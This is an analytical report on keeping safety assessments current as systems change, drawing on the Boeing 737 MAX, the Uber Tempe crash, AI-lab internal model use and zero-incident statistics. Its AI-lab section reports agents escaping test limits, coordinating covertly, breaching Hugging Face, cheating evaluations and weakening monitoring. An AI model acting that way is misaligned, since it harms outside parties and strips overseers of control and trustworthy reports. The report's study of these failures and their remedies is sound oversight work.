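Amazon reportedly began requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes after its outages, though the company denies introducing such a rule. That requirement would shift more of the reviewing to the people with the least time for it. A cap on how many changes each author can have waiting for review would reduce the amount of reviewing. The team of ten in the earlier example would still merge 30 changes a day, but its developers would have to choose which of the agents' 45 changes were worth reviewing. The team would lose some of the extra output, which may be why companies have been quicker to automate review than to limit the number of changes submitted for it.

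## When a system's authority grows after its safety assessment

A safety assessment covers one version of a system in one setting, with particular people and safeguards around it. Engineers usually judge each later change against the version just before it, so even a careful reviewer can miss the cumulative effect. If every change looks small, nobody sees a reason to redo the assessment, and the old approval ends up covering a system its reviewers never saw. This happened at Tarn when the agent's model and tools changed after the risk officer's October approval.

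The most thoroughly investigated example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

### How MCAS changed after its first assessment

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher. This changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted without pilot input when a sensor measured a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

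Boeing first assessed the dangers of MCAS in a flight simulator in late 2012. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the plane handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions and let it move the stabiliser about four times as far. The table draws on *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety investigators (KNKT), and *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from NASA and ten aviation authorities.

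| | As assessed in 2012 | After March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest movement of the stabiliser | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees at low speed, 0.65 at high speed |
| Time to move that far, at 0.27 degrees a second | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds at low speed |
| Where MCAS could act | High-speed manoeuvres with high G-force | Also at low speed and normal G-force |
| Hazard rating for an unwanted activation | Major | Major |
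| Sensor failure simulated | No | No |

"Major" meant a significant loss of safety margin or a significantly higher workload for the crew. It is two levels below "catastrophic".

The higher limit made the pilots' reaction time much more important. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. Under the old limit, MCAS would already have stopped by then, so even with a slower response the stabiliser would have moved only 0.6 degrees. Under the new limit, it would have moved 1.1 degrees after four seconds and continued for another five if the pilots had not responded.

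The extension to low speed also made MCAS more dependent on one sensor. Each plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. The original design also required a high G-force, so a false reading in ordinary flight should not have triggered it. Once MCAS could act at normal G-force, a single faulty sensor could set it off.

MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times. An earlier version, which Boeing had built for a US Air Force refuelling tanker, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, took data from at least two sensors and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the control column.

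### What Boeing reassessed

Boeing reassessed MCAS in 2016. Pilots tried the full 2.5-degree movement in a simulator at low speed and rated it "minor", one level below "major". Engineers reused the 2012 results for high speed because the limit on movement there had barely changed. They also decided that pilots did not need to test a three-second failure at low speed, since it would move the stabiliser less than the full 2.5 degrees. The overall rating stayed at "major".

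This was a reasonable way to check whether the new limit changed the earlier answer. But in both years Boeing simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor failure that might cause it. A false reading could also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots in the simulator had none of these distractions. AirInsight, an aviation analysis site, quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that a "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

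The four-second assumption came from guidance for test pilots, who know which failure to expect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting it and cited NASA research in which airline pilots took substantially longer. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in the simulator and found the result "catastrophic". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, says that Boeing repeatedly cited this result in internal documents but never gave it to the regulator, because no rule specifically required it to.

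Another part of the safety case depended on MCAS being dangerous only in rare conditions. Some failures counted as "hazardous", the level between "major" and "catastrophic", and could have a probability of no more than one in ten million. The safety assessment multiplied the probability of a system failure by one in 1,000 because the plane would seldom be in the relevant part of its flight range, so the system itself only had to meet a target of one in 10,000. The review team said this approach was not standard. Even where such an adjustment is valid, engineers need to recalculate it when they extend a system into more common conditions.

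The team found that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment had not been updated to describe the low-speed extension, and that later safety assessments were not updated consistently. Boeing's chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

### What the regulator was told, and what it delegated

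The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX as a new version of a plane it had first approved in 1967. Under its rule for changed products, the manufacturer has to show that the changed parts, and any parts they affect, meet the applicable standards, but does not have to reassess the rest. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim.

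Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It says it told the FAA on numerous occasions that MCAS had been expanded to work at low speeds, and that FAA staff observed the expanded version during test flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agrees that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but found that the information was fragmented and went to disconnected groups. Both accounts can be true, because different FAA employees could each have known a correct fact about MCAS without anyone knowing enough to see the danger.

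On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's programme leaders approved the MCAS redesign. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

The FAA also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans. It originally kept the approval of two important safety analyses covering MCAS, but delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the plane that March.

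Delegation gives a regulator access to expertise it could not otherwise afford, and most aviation authorities use it. The review team concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself make certification unsafe if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. In December 2015, one of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The question stayed inside Boeing because no rule required anyone to pass it on to the FAA. Because Boeing paid these employees, their approval was not an oversight review in the sense used here.

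### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car fitted with Uber's self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes several decisions that together left one person responsible for preventing a crash.

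Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. According to Smart Cities Dive, it identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid hard braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay at that point, in which a car at about 45 mph travels 20 metres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash, and Uber was relying on the operator to step in.

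Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The second operator had mainly recorded how the system behaved, but could also notice a colleague looking at a phone. The car had a camera facing the operator, but Uber rarely checked the recordings. On the night of the crash, the operator was looking down towards her phone and did not look up until about a second before impact.

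The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, a lapse in monitoring, and criticised Uber for failing to guard against it. Each decision had made the operator's attention more important, but Uber had not made sure she was paying attention. Similarly, Boeing's redesign of MCAS relied more on quick reactions from pilots, most of whom did not know MCAS existed.

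Unlike Boeing, Uber had no thorough original assessment to go out of date. It had no formal safety plan, and the NTSB found that it lacked risk assessment methods and staff with a background in safety management. Uber increased its software's actual autonomy when it switched off Volvo's braking and removed an operator, because both could have stopped the software or corrected its mistakes. Neither change gave the software new abilities, so a review that looks only at new features would miss them.

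### Baselines, impact analysis and a limit on cumulative change

Engineers can keep an approval up to date by combining three practices. They record a baseline, which describes the system the reviewers approved and the assumptions the reviewers made about it. Before each later change, they use an impact analysis to find which of those assumptions, and which test results, would no longer hold. They also limit how much the system can change in total before it needs a new full assessment.

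A useful baseline for MCAS would have included the sentence "MCAS cannot move the stabiliser more than 0.6 degrees, however slowly the pilot reacts." Anyone proposing to raise the limit to 2.5 degrees would then have had to explain why the system was still safe without that protection. A baseline for Uber's car would have listed the two operators and Volvo's emergency braking, although they were not part of Uber's software.

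An impact analysis works best before a company has spent money on the change. In late 2018 Boeing stopped putting copper foil that protects against lightning on parts of the 787's wings. It built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before asking the FAA. FAA specialists rejected the change, but their managers overruled them a week later. A senior FAA official said manufacturers may build what they like at their own financial risk, as long as they do not deliver it without approval. One of his colleagues thought Boeing was using the cost of scrapping finished wings to pressure the agency.

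The third practice addresses a weakness that Joint Authorities Technical Review found in the changed-product rule. The team judged that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately deal with their cumulative effects. It recommended evaluating how every change affects the whole aircraft, with more work for changes that affect it more. It also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards and needs a new certificate.

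This is expert judgement, and the team did not test whether such a limit would prevent accidents. The team also noted that airliners certified under the existing system had a very good record, with about one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years. Many changes had therefore gone through the system safely.

Requiring a new assessment also does not guarantee a good decision. In 1997 the FAA accepted the layout of the rudder cables on an earlier 737, although fragments from an exploding engine might cut them. It wrote that new engines or more thrust would require it to review this position. The MAX had new engines, so the FAA reviewed the cables again. At least 18 of its officials, 13 of them technical experts, advised against accepting the design, but the reviewers did not have the final say, and senior managers accepted it.

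### Applying this to an AI agent

An AI agent can change more often than an aircraft, and different people control its parts. The supplier updates the model, engineers add tools, and an administrator sets permissions. The risk officer at Tarn would need to record all of these, along with the number of copies running, the data they can read and the people who check their work. Tarn would also need an agreement that the supplier will not replace the model without notice. An impact analysis might then look like this:

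| Change at Tarn | What it affects | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers reword the agent's log summaries | Nothing the agent can do | Record it and run a short test |
| The supplier replaces the model | Every result that depended on how the old model behaved | Repeat the October tests before switching |
| Engineers add a tool that alters the database structure | The assumption that the agent could change only individual records | Full review |
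| The night shift loses the engineer who approves changes | The assumption that someone reads each change | Full review, although the software is the same |

Tarn must also consider how changes combine. Suppose the old model stopped and reported an error when a database command failed, while the new one tries other methods. This might be an improvement when the agent can edit only individual records. With the new tool, however, the agent might respond to a failed command by changing the database's structure. Testing the new model without the tool, or the tool with the old model, would not reveal this. Six changes can form 15 pairs, so Tarn should test the complete agent as it will run.

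Barkett and colleagues want AI developers to treat earlier successful releases as "precedent rather than proof" and to produce new safety evidence for each more capable generation. This requirement would have made Tarn run new tests when the supplier replaced the model, but it would not have covered the new tool or the missing engineer, since neither change involved a new generation of model.

Small declines in performance are also difficult to measure. Suppose 2% of the agent's database changes contain a mistake, and each update raises this rate by a tenth. After eight updates, the rate is 4.3%. Tarn would need to check about 80,000 changes from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the first step, from 2% to 2.2%. At sixty a day, that would take more than three years. It would need about 900 from each version, or roughly two weeks' worth, to have the same chance of detecting the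 total increase.

Tarn should therefore compare each new version with the one the risk officer approved, as well as with the previous one. It should also require a full review at set points, such as after eight minor changes or six months, regardless of measured performance. The number eight is arbitrary, but even an arbitrary limit ensures that somebody eventually looks at the whole agent again. Legal requirements for a new assessment are a separate question, and a company may need a stricter limit than the law sets.

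### Whether reassessment would block improvements

If every change needed a full review, Tarn would have to stop improving its agent. The October review took two weeks, so 40 changes a year would take 80 weeks of the risk officer's time. If four of the changes needed a full review and the other 36 took two hours each, she would need about ten weeks. That is still a lot of time for one agent, and Tarn would have to decide whether the agent justified it.

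Delaying a safety fix can also be dangerous. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber, its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available again. Keeping the old software on the road for weeks while these improvements awaited review would have made little sense, although Uber could also have stopped testing until the review was finished.

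But a company cannot exempt a change from review just because it calls the change a safety fix. Boeing extended MCAS to improve the plane's behaviour near a stall, and Uber added a one-second delay to prevent unnecessary hard braking. Both changes addressed a real problem and created another. A better rule would depend on what the change does. Tarn could let engineers immediately remove a permission, lower a spending limit or add an approval step, and have the risk officer check for side effects afterwards. A fix that lets the agent do more, or removes a safeguard, would need her approval first. In an emergency, she could approve it for a few days while she completes the review.

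When smaller changes get lighter checks, people have a reason to describe their changes as small, as Boeing's employees did with MCAS. The engineers who want a change should therefore not decide how much review it needs. At Tarn, the risk officer could decide from a one-page description, and occasionally fully review a change she had classed as minor. If several of these changes turned out to matter, she would know that the threshold for a full review was too high.

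## How AI laboratories use new models internally before full review

At Tarn, the engineers could at least compare later changes with what the risk officer had approved in October. An AI laboratory may have no such approval when it starts using its own new model internally, because it runs many of its checks only before a public release. Internal use begins earlier, and some models are never released.

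### Why a review before release comes late

A company can require a review before a model's release date, but internal use can begin gradually, with no step that looks like a launch. For example, a researcher tries an unfinished version of the model, a colleague connects it to the company's code, and somebody leaves it running overnight. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both in use inside their companies before the public could use them. Rules triggered by public deployment miss the risks of this period, although a few laws now cover some internal use. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

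Internal users may also give a new model more access than any customer could. A customer's agent works on the customer's files, usually behind the developer's safety filters, while an agent inside the laboratory may work on the code that trains and tests the next model. Bodkin and colleagues warn that if a flaw in this work ends up in a trained model, the developer may never detect it, or may have to retrain the model. A review at release can keep a model from customers, but it does not undo any work the model has already done on its successor.

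### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* describes evidence that the chatbot was already causing serious problems there before its Western launch.

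When the New York Times reported a similar claim in June 2024, Microsoft denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that some of the tests had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

The users were members of the public, so this went beyond internal use, but the same gap can arise whenever a company treats something as a test and starts it before the review that a release would need. In 2023, Microsoft said that it and OpenAI had defined capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". A public test would arguably count as a first release, but use by the company's own staff would not. In August 2026, after a model that it used only internally had attacked another company, OpenAI said it was extending its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves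 as its developers intend, to such models.

### How much research AI already does

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In August 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work and at least collaborates on more than 90%. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. The person can approve the output without understanding it, so the 26% could include anything from closely supervised work to work approved at a glance.

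OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and much worse at writing the code that runs finished models (25%). These figures do not measure how much work goes unreviewed, because a person may still check a task that an agent finished alone. But by OpenAI's estimate, agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and someone has to be able to identify which ones.

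The amount of agent work makes it difficult to check. By September, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If a researcher needed an hour to check each day of agent work, checking would take about three hours a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

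Some staff say they have largely stopped reading the code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A colleague who uses the pseudonym roon said that staff have no choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first one produced. He added that people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a process at Anthropic where automatic reviews check the agents' work and people step in only for exceptions.

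Bodkin and colleagues collected these remarks to support their case for audits, and a few people cannot speak for whole companies. But the speakers were describing their own work or their company's, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how little people read. If their accounts are typical, many of the laboratories' agents operate at "act and report" on the scale used earlier, even where a person formally approves the result.

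### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, over which California later sued OpenAI, resulted from internal tests in which OpenAI measured how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

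| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Did not get this to the leaders who later handled the July response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents using the message board during a test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
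| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had breached its systems | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to connect the agents with the breach | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

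Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day after testing resumed, and compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI's monitoring found the message board in June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or why it mattered. They dealt with a compromised service, a familiar security problem. No team was clearly responsible for the less familiar question of why agents that should have been working alone were cooperating to get around their limits. Something similar happened with MCAS, when different people at the FAA each knew some of the facts.

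By 27 June the responders had already traced this alert to real activity, so their decision to let the test continue is harder to defend than a failure to notice the activity would have been. The signs are easier to recognise in hindsight, and security staff handle many alerts that turn out to be harmless. Stopping a test for each one would be expensive.

A review before the tests began might not have prevented the attack, because on paper the agents had very little autonomy and OpenAI had tested the environment meant to contain them. The observations in late May showed that the agents actually had much more autonomy, which gave OpenAI reason to reopen its earlier judgement.

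### Safeguards that customers had and internal tests did not

OpenAI ran the tests without many of the protections it gives customers. It left out the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, because they would have hidden how capable the models were. It also left out a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of misbehaviour, although the monitor already covered most internal use of coding agents and many training runs. The reason for removing the filters does not apply to the monitor, which could have alerted staff without stopping the models from attempting the tasks.

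OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That result probably overstates how well the monitor would do against an unfamiliar problem, since staff improved it using lessons from the same incident. An alert is also useful only if people act on it, and the one on 27 June did not stop the test.

In another experiment after the attack, OpenAI gave the agents the same instructions and supporting software that its customers' agents have. With these, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by more than 99%. This preliminary result suggests that the same underlying model can be much more dangerous inside the company than in the version customers use.

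### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). For Astra-class models, the requirement also covers everyday use with tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes of receiving one of the most serious alerts that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

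Under the 30-minute rule, OpenAI's staff must now show that an alarm is false before work can continue. Before the *Challenger* launch, by contrast, engineers had to prove that flying was dangerous. If the rule had existed on 27 June and the alert had counted as serious enough, the responders would have had to pause the test because they knew the activity was real.

OpenAI is also writing rules on which warning signs staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it. The restart rule addresses the mistake of early July most directly, provided the approver knows about earlier warnings. After the damage, OpenAI also took the expensive step of pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

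Much of the plan depends on models revealing their intentions in their written reasoning. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed two recent cases in which agents read routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

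People outside a laboratory may hear about such incidents late or not at all. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a little-used German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in evaluations. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, and said the industry had no standard for disclosing incidents of this kind.

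The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing before release.

### The case for using models early

Laboratories have good reasons to run a model before they fully understand it. Staff can find faults before customers do. A laboratory also needs to know what a model can do before it can choose the right safeguards for release, which is why some evaluations need weaker safeguards. A complete review requires running the model, so some internal use has to come first. Early access can also help with defence. After the attack, OpenAI used its own models to search its infrastructure for weaknesses.

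These arguments support testing a model more than putting it to work. A small team can look for faults while the model has only copies of the company's code and cannot reach live systems. Giving the model to every researcher would reveal more faults because they would use it in more ways, but it would also expose the company to those faults before anyone had looked for them.

### Whether keeping a model internal makes it safe

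By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to keep the strongest models inside the companies permanently. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some people thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One proposal would give customers products for fields such as science and mathematics but keep the most capable models internal.

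Keeping a model internal reduces some risks, because criminals cannot simply sign up to use it and the developer can shut it down without disrupting customers. However, shutting down every copy can be hard. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July they shut down another version they had found later.

Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The Hugging Face attack supports this view because a model that no customer could use still harmed another company. Restricting access protects against misuse by outsiders, but it does little about a model that exceeds its instructions while working on the developer's own systems, and it gives outsiders fewer chances to discover the problem.

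OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Slower releases would reduce the internal risk only if the requirements also covered internal use, and could increase it if staff spent the extra months working with the model. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

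Mills's sources were unnamed, and their accounts cannot show what share of employees agree with them. Some senior staff have raised similar concerns publicly. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

### Reviews before first use and before more access

One remedy is to require a review before a model's first internal use outside isolated tests, and another before each increase in its access, such as moving from copies of code to the real codebase or from suggesting experiments to starting them. Reviewers would need to test whether the limits hold when the model tries to get past them, because OpenAI's agents would have looked safe from a list of their permissions. They would also need to know who is watching the model and who can stop it. Permission to change the monitoring system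 should be the hardest to obtain, because a mistake there could hide mistakes elsewhere.

A laboratory produces too many versions of a model to review each one fully. It could instead require a new review when a version is substantially more capable than the last one reviewed, when its access grows, or when staff see it exceed its limits. Under the last condition, the late-May observations would have triggered a review six weeks before the attack.

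Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal by Lifland and colleagues for a compulsory delay before a new model may do AI research. A fixed delay would be easy to check and would give reviewers time to work, but it would not make a model safer unless someone examined the model. A laboratory that waited alone would also lose the model's help with research while its rivals continued, so it would face strong pressure to shorten the delay.

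Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, which would test whether people still understand the work that AI does for them. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, development that depends on that research would stop until they could. After repeated failures, their unit would temporarily lose permission to release models and would have to roll back affected releases.

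A pilot of 22 audits would have an estimated 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one in ten pieces of work would fail. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time but only about 150 hours of laboratory staff time, not counting the time to set up access. No laboratory has tried it. The audits would not detect a model that misbehaves during a test, but they could show whether the person approving an agent's research is able to refuse it.

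Reviewers with nothing to gain may be harder to find for internal use than for a release. Researchers want a more capable model for their own work, and so do many safety staff, who use models to test other models. Reviewers whose projects would go faster with the new model benefit from approving it, even if they have no part in building or selling it.

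## How much a record without incidents proves

A record without incidents usually proves less than people expect. Reviewers will usually see how many tasks an agent has completed without an incident, such as the several hundred restarts at Tarn. People tend to take such a record as proof of safety, much as participants in the near-miss experiments mistook luck for good management.

### The rule of three

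Suppose that every task has the same probability of failure, *p*, and that the outcome of one task does not affect the next. Each task succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability of *n* successes in a row is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this equal to 5% and solve for *p*. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

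*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* tasks without a failure, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. After 300 clean restarts the bound is 1%, so the record does not rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. Shorter records need the exact formula. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), Taneja and Weber calculate that ten clean approvals, a common threshold for trusting an agent, do not rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

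Suppose that an agent destroys data once in every 10,000 tasks on average. It has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without destroying any. A company would need about 30,000 tasks without data loss to support the claim that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000. At Tarn's sixty database changes a day, that would take 500 days. Even at that rate of data loss, a company that gave the agent a million tasks a year could expect to lose data about 100 times.

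The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises that before accepting a report of no side effects, readers ask how thoroughly researchers looked for them. If Tarn notices only half of its agent's failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The tasks must be reasonably varied too, since a thousand restarts of the same service may test little more than one restart.

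### Self-driving cars and safety-critical software

In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than human drivers'. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If the cars were in fact 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

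At the same speed, a fleet of 5,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in three months. But the company would first have to put all 5,000 on public roads, so it would get most of the evidence after making the decision the evidence was meant to inform.

Some software has to be far more reliable than this. For civil aircraft, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found that an observer who has no prior knowledge of the failure rate and sees *t* hours without a failure should give only even odds that the system will run for another *t* hours before it fails. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, engineers would therefore have to test the system for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without seeing it fail.

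Other kinds of evidence also have limited value. If a development method has produced five successful systems out of five, and we know nothing else about it, the same kind of reasoning gives a one-in-seven chance that the sixth will fall short. Engineers can design a physical part to withstand more stress than it will encounter in use, but software usually has no comparable measure of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of events.

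Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt then becomes whether the test set-up is trustworthy. The same doubt applies to AI agents. A developer could run an agent through a million simulated database changes, but the bound would hold only for databases like the simulated ones.

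### What prior evidence adds

The rule of three ignores everything people knew before the first task, but Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge. The reviewer first estimates how probable each failure rate is (the prior), then uses the record to update those probabilities.

Suppose Tarn's risk officer thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent destroys data once in a million tasks, and a 10% chance that it does so once in 10,000. After 1,000 clean tasks, the probability of the worse rate falls only from 10% to 9.1%, because an agent with either rate would probably have produced that record. After 30,000 clean tasks it falls to 0.6%.

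When a record is short, the estimated risk depends mostly on the prior, meaning what someone believed before seeing the record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs easier to see on scans. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, which is 12 times the old risk. But for someone who already expected the two agents to be about equally safe, and was 95% sure that the new one was less than five times as risky, the upper bound is 0.11%.

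Even with a "neutral" prior, the bound on the incident rate depends on which prior is chosen. Winkler and colleagues show that after ten trials without an incident, such priors can give bounds anywhere from almost zero to 24%.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) recalculates the 275 million miles using a cautious Bayesian method. The assessor states only one belief, and the method assumes the least favourable prior that fits it. An assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that a car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

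A prior this influential needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. At Tarn, the risk officer could reasonably base confidence on credentials that do not let the agent delete a table. The head of operations' feeling that the agent is reliable would be poor evidence, especially if it came from the same clean record, because the risk officer would then be counting that record twice.

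### Why a clean record overstates safety

All these calculations assume that future tasks will resemble past ones. When a company gives an agent more autonomy, they usually don't.

Organisations tend to give an agent harder tasks as they come to trust it. Suppose Tarn's agent has done 3,000 clean restarts and 20 clean database changes. Together they give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, but the database changes alone give 14%, and those are the changes Tarn is thinking of leaving unchecked. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, describes in qualitative terms how failures change with autonomy. When an agent only advises, its failures mostly waste time or mislead people, whereas an agent that acts can make unsafe changes. Years of good advice are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would recover from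 its own bad change.

A new model or tool also restarts part of the count. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death when the company updates it. If assessors are 99% sure that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one, it needs another 19 million miles without a death. If they are only 80% sure, it needs 170 million. That is more than the original version needed, because the assessors had strong evidence for the original design and now have a 20% doubt about its replacement. A long trend of improvement does not remove the doubt, because the latest update could still have made things worse. After a change of model, Tarn should start its count again unless it has good evidence that the new model is no worse, such as results from running both on the same tasks.

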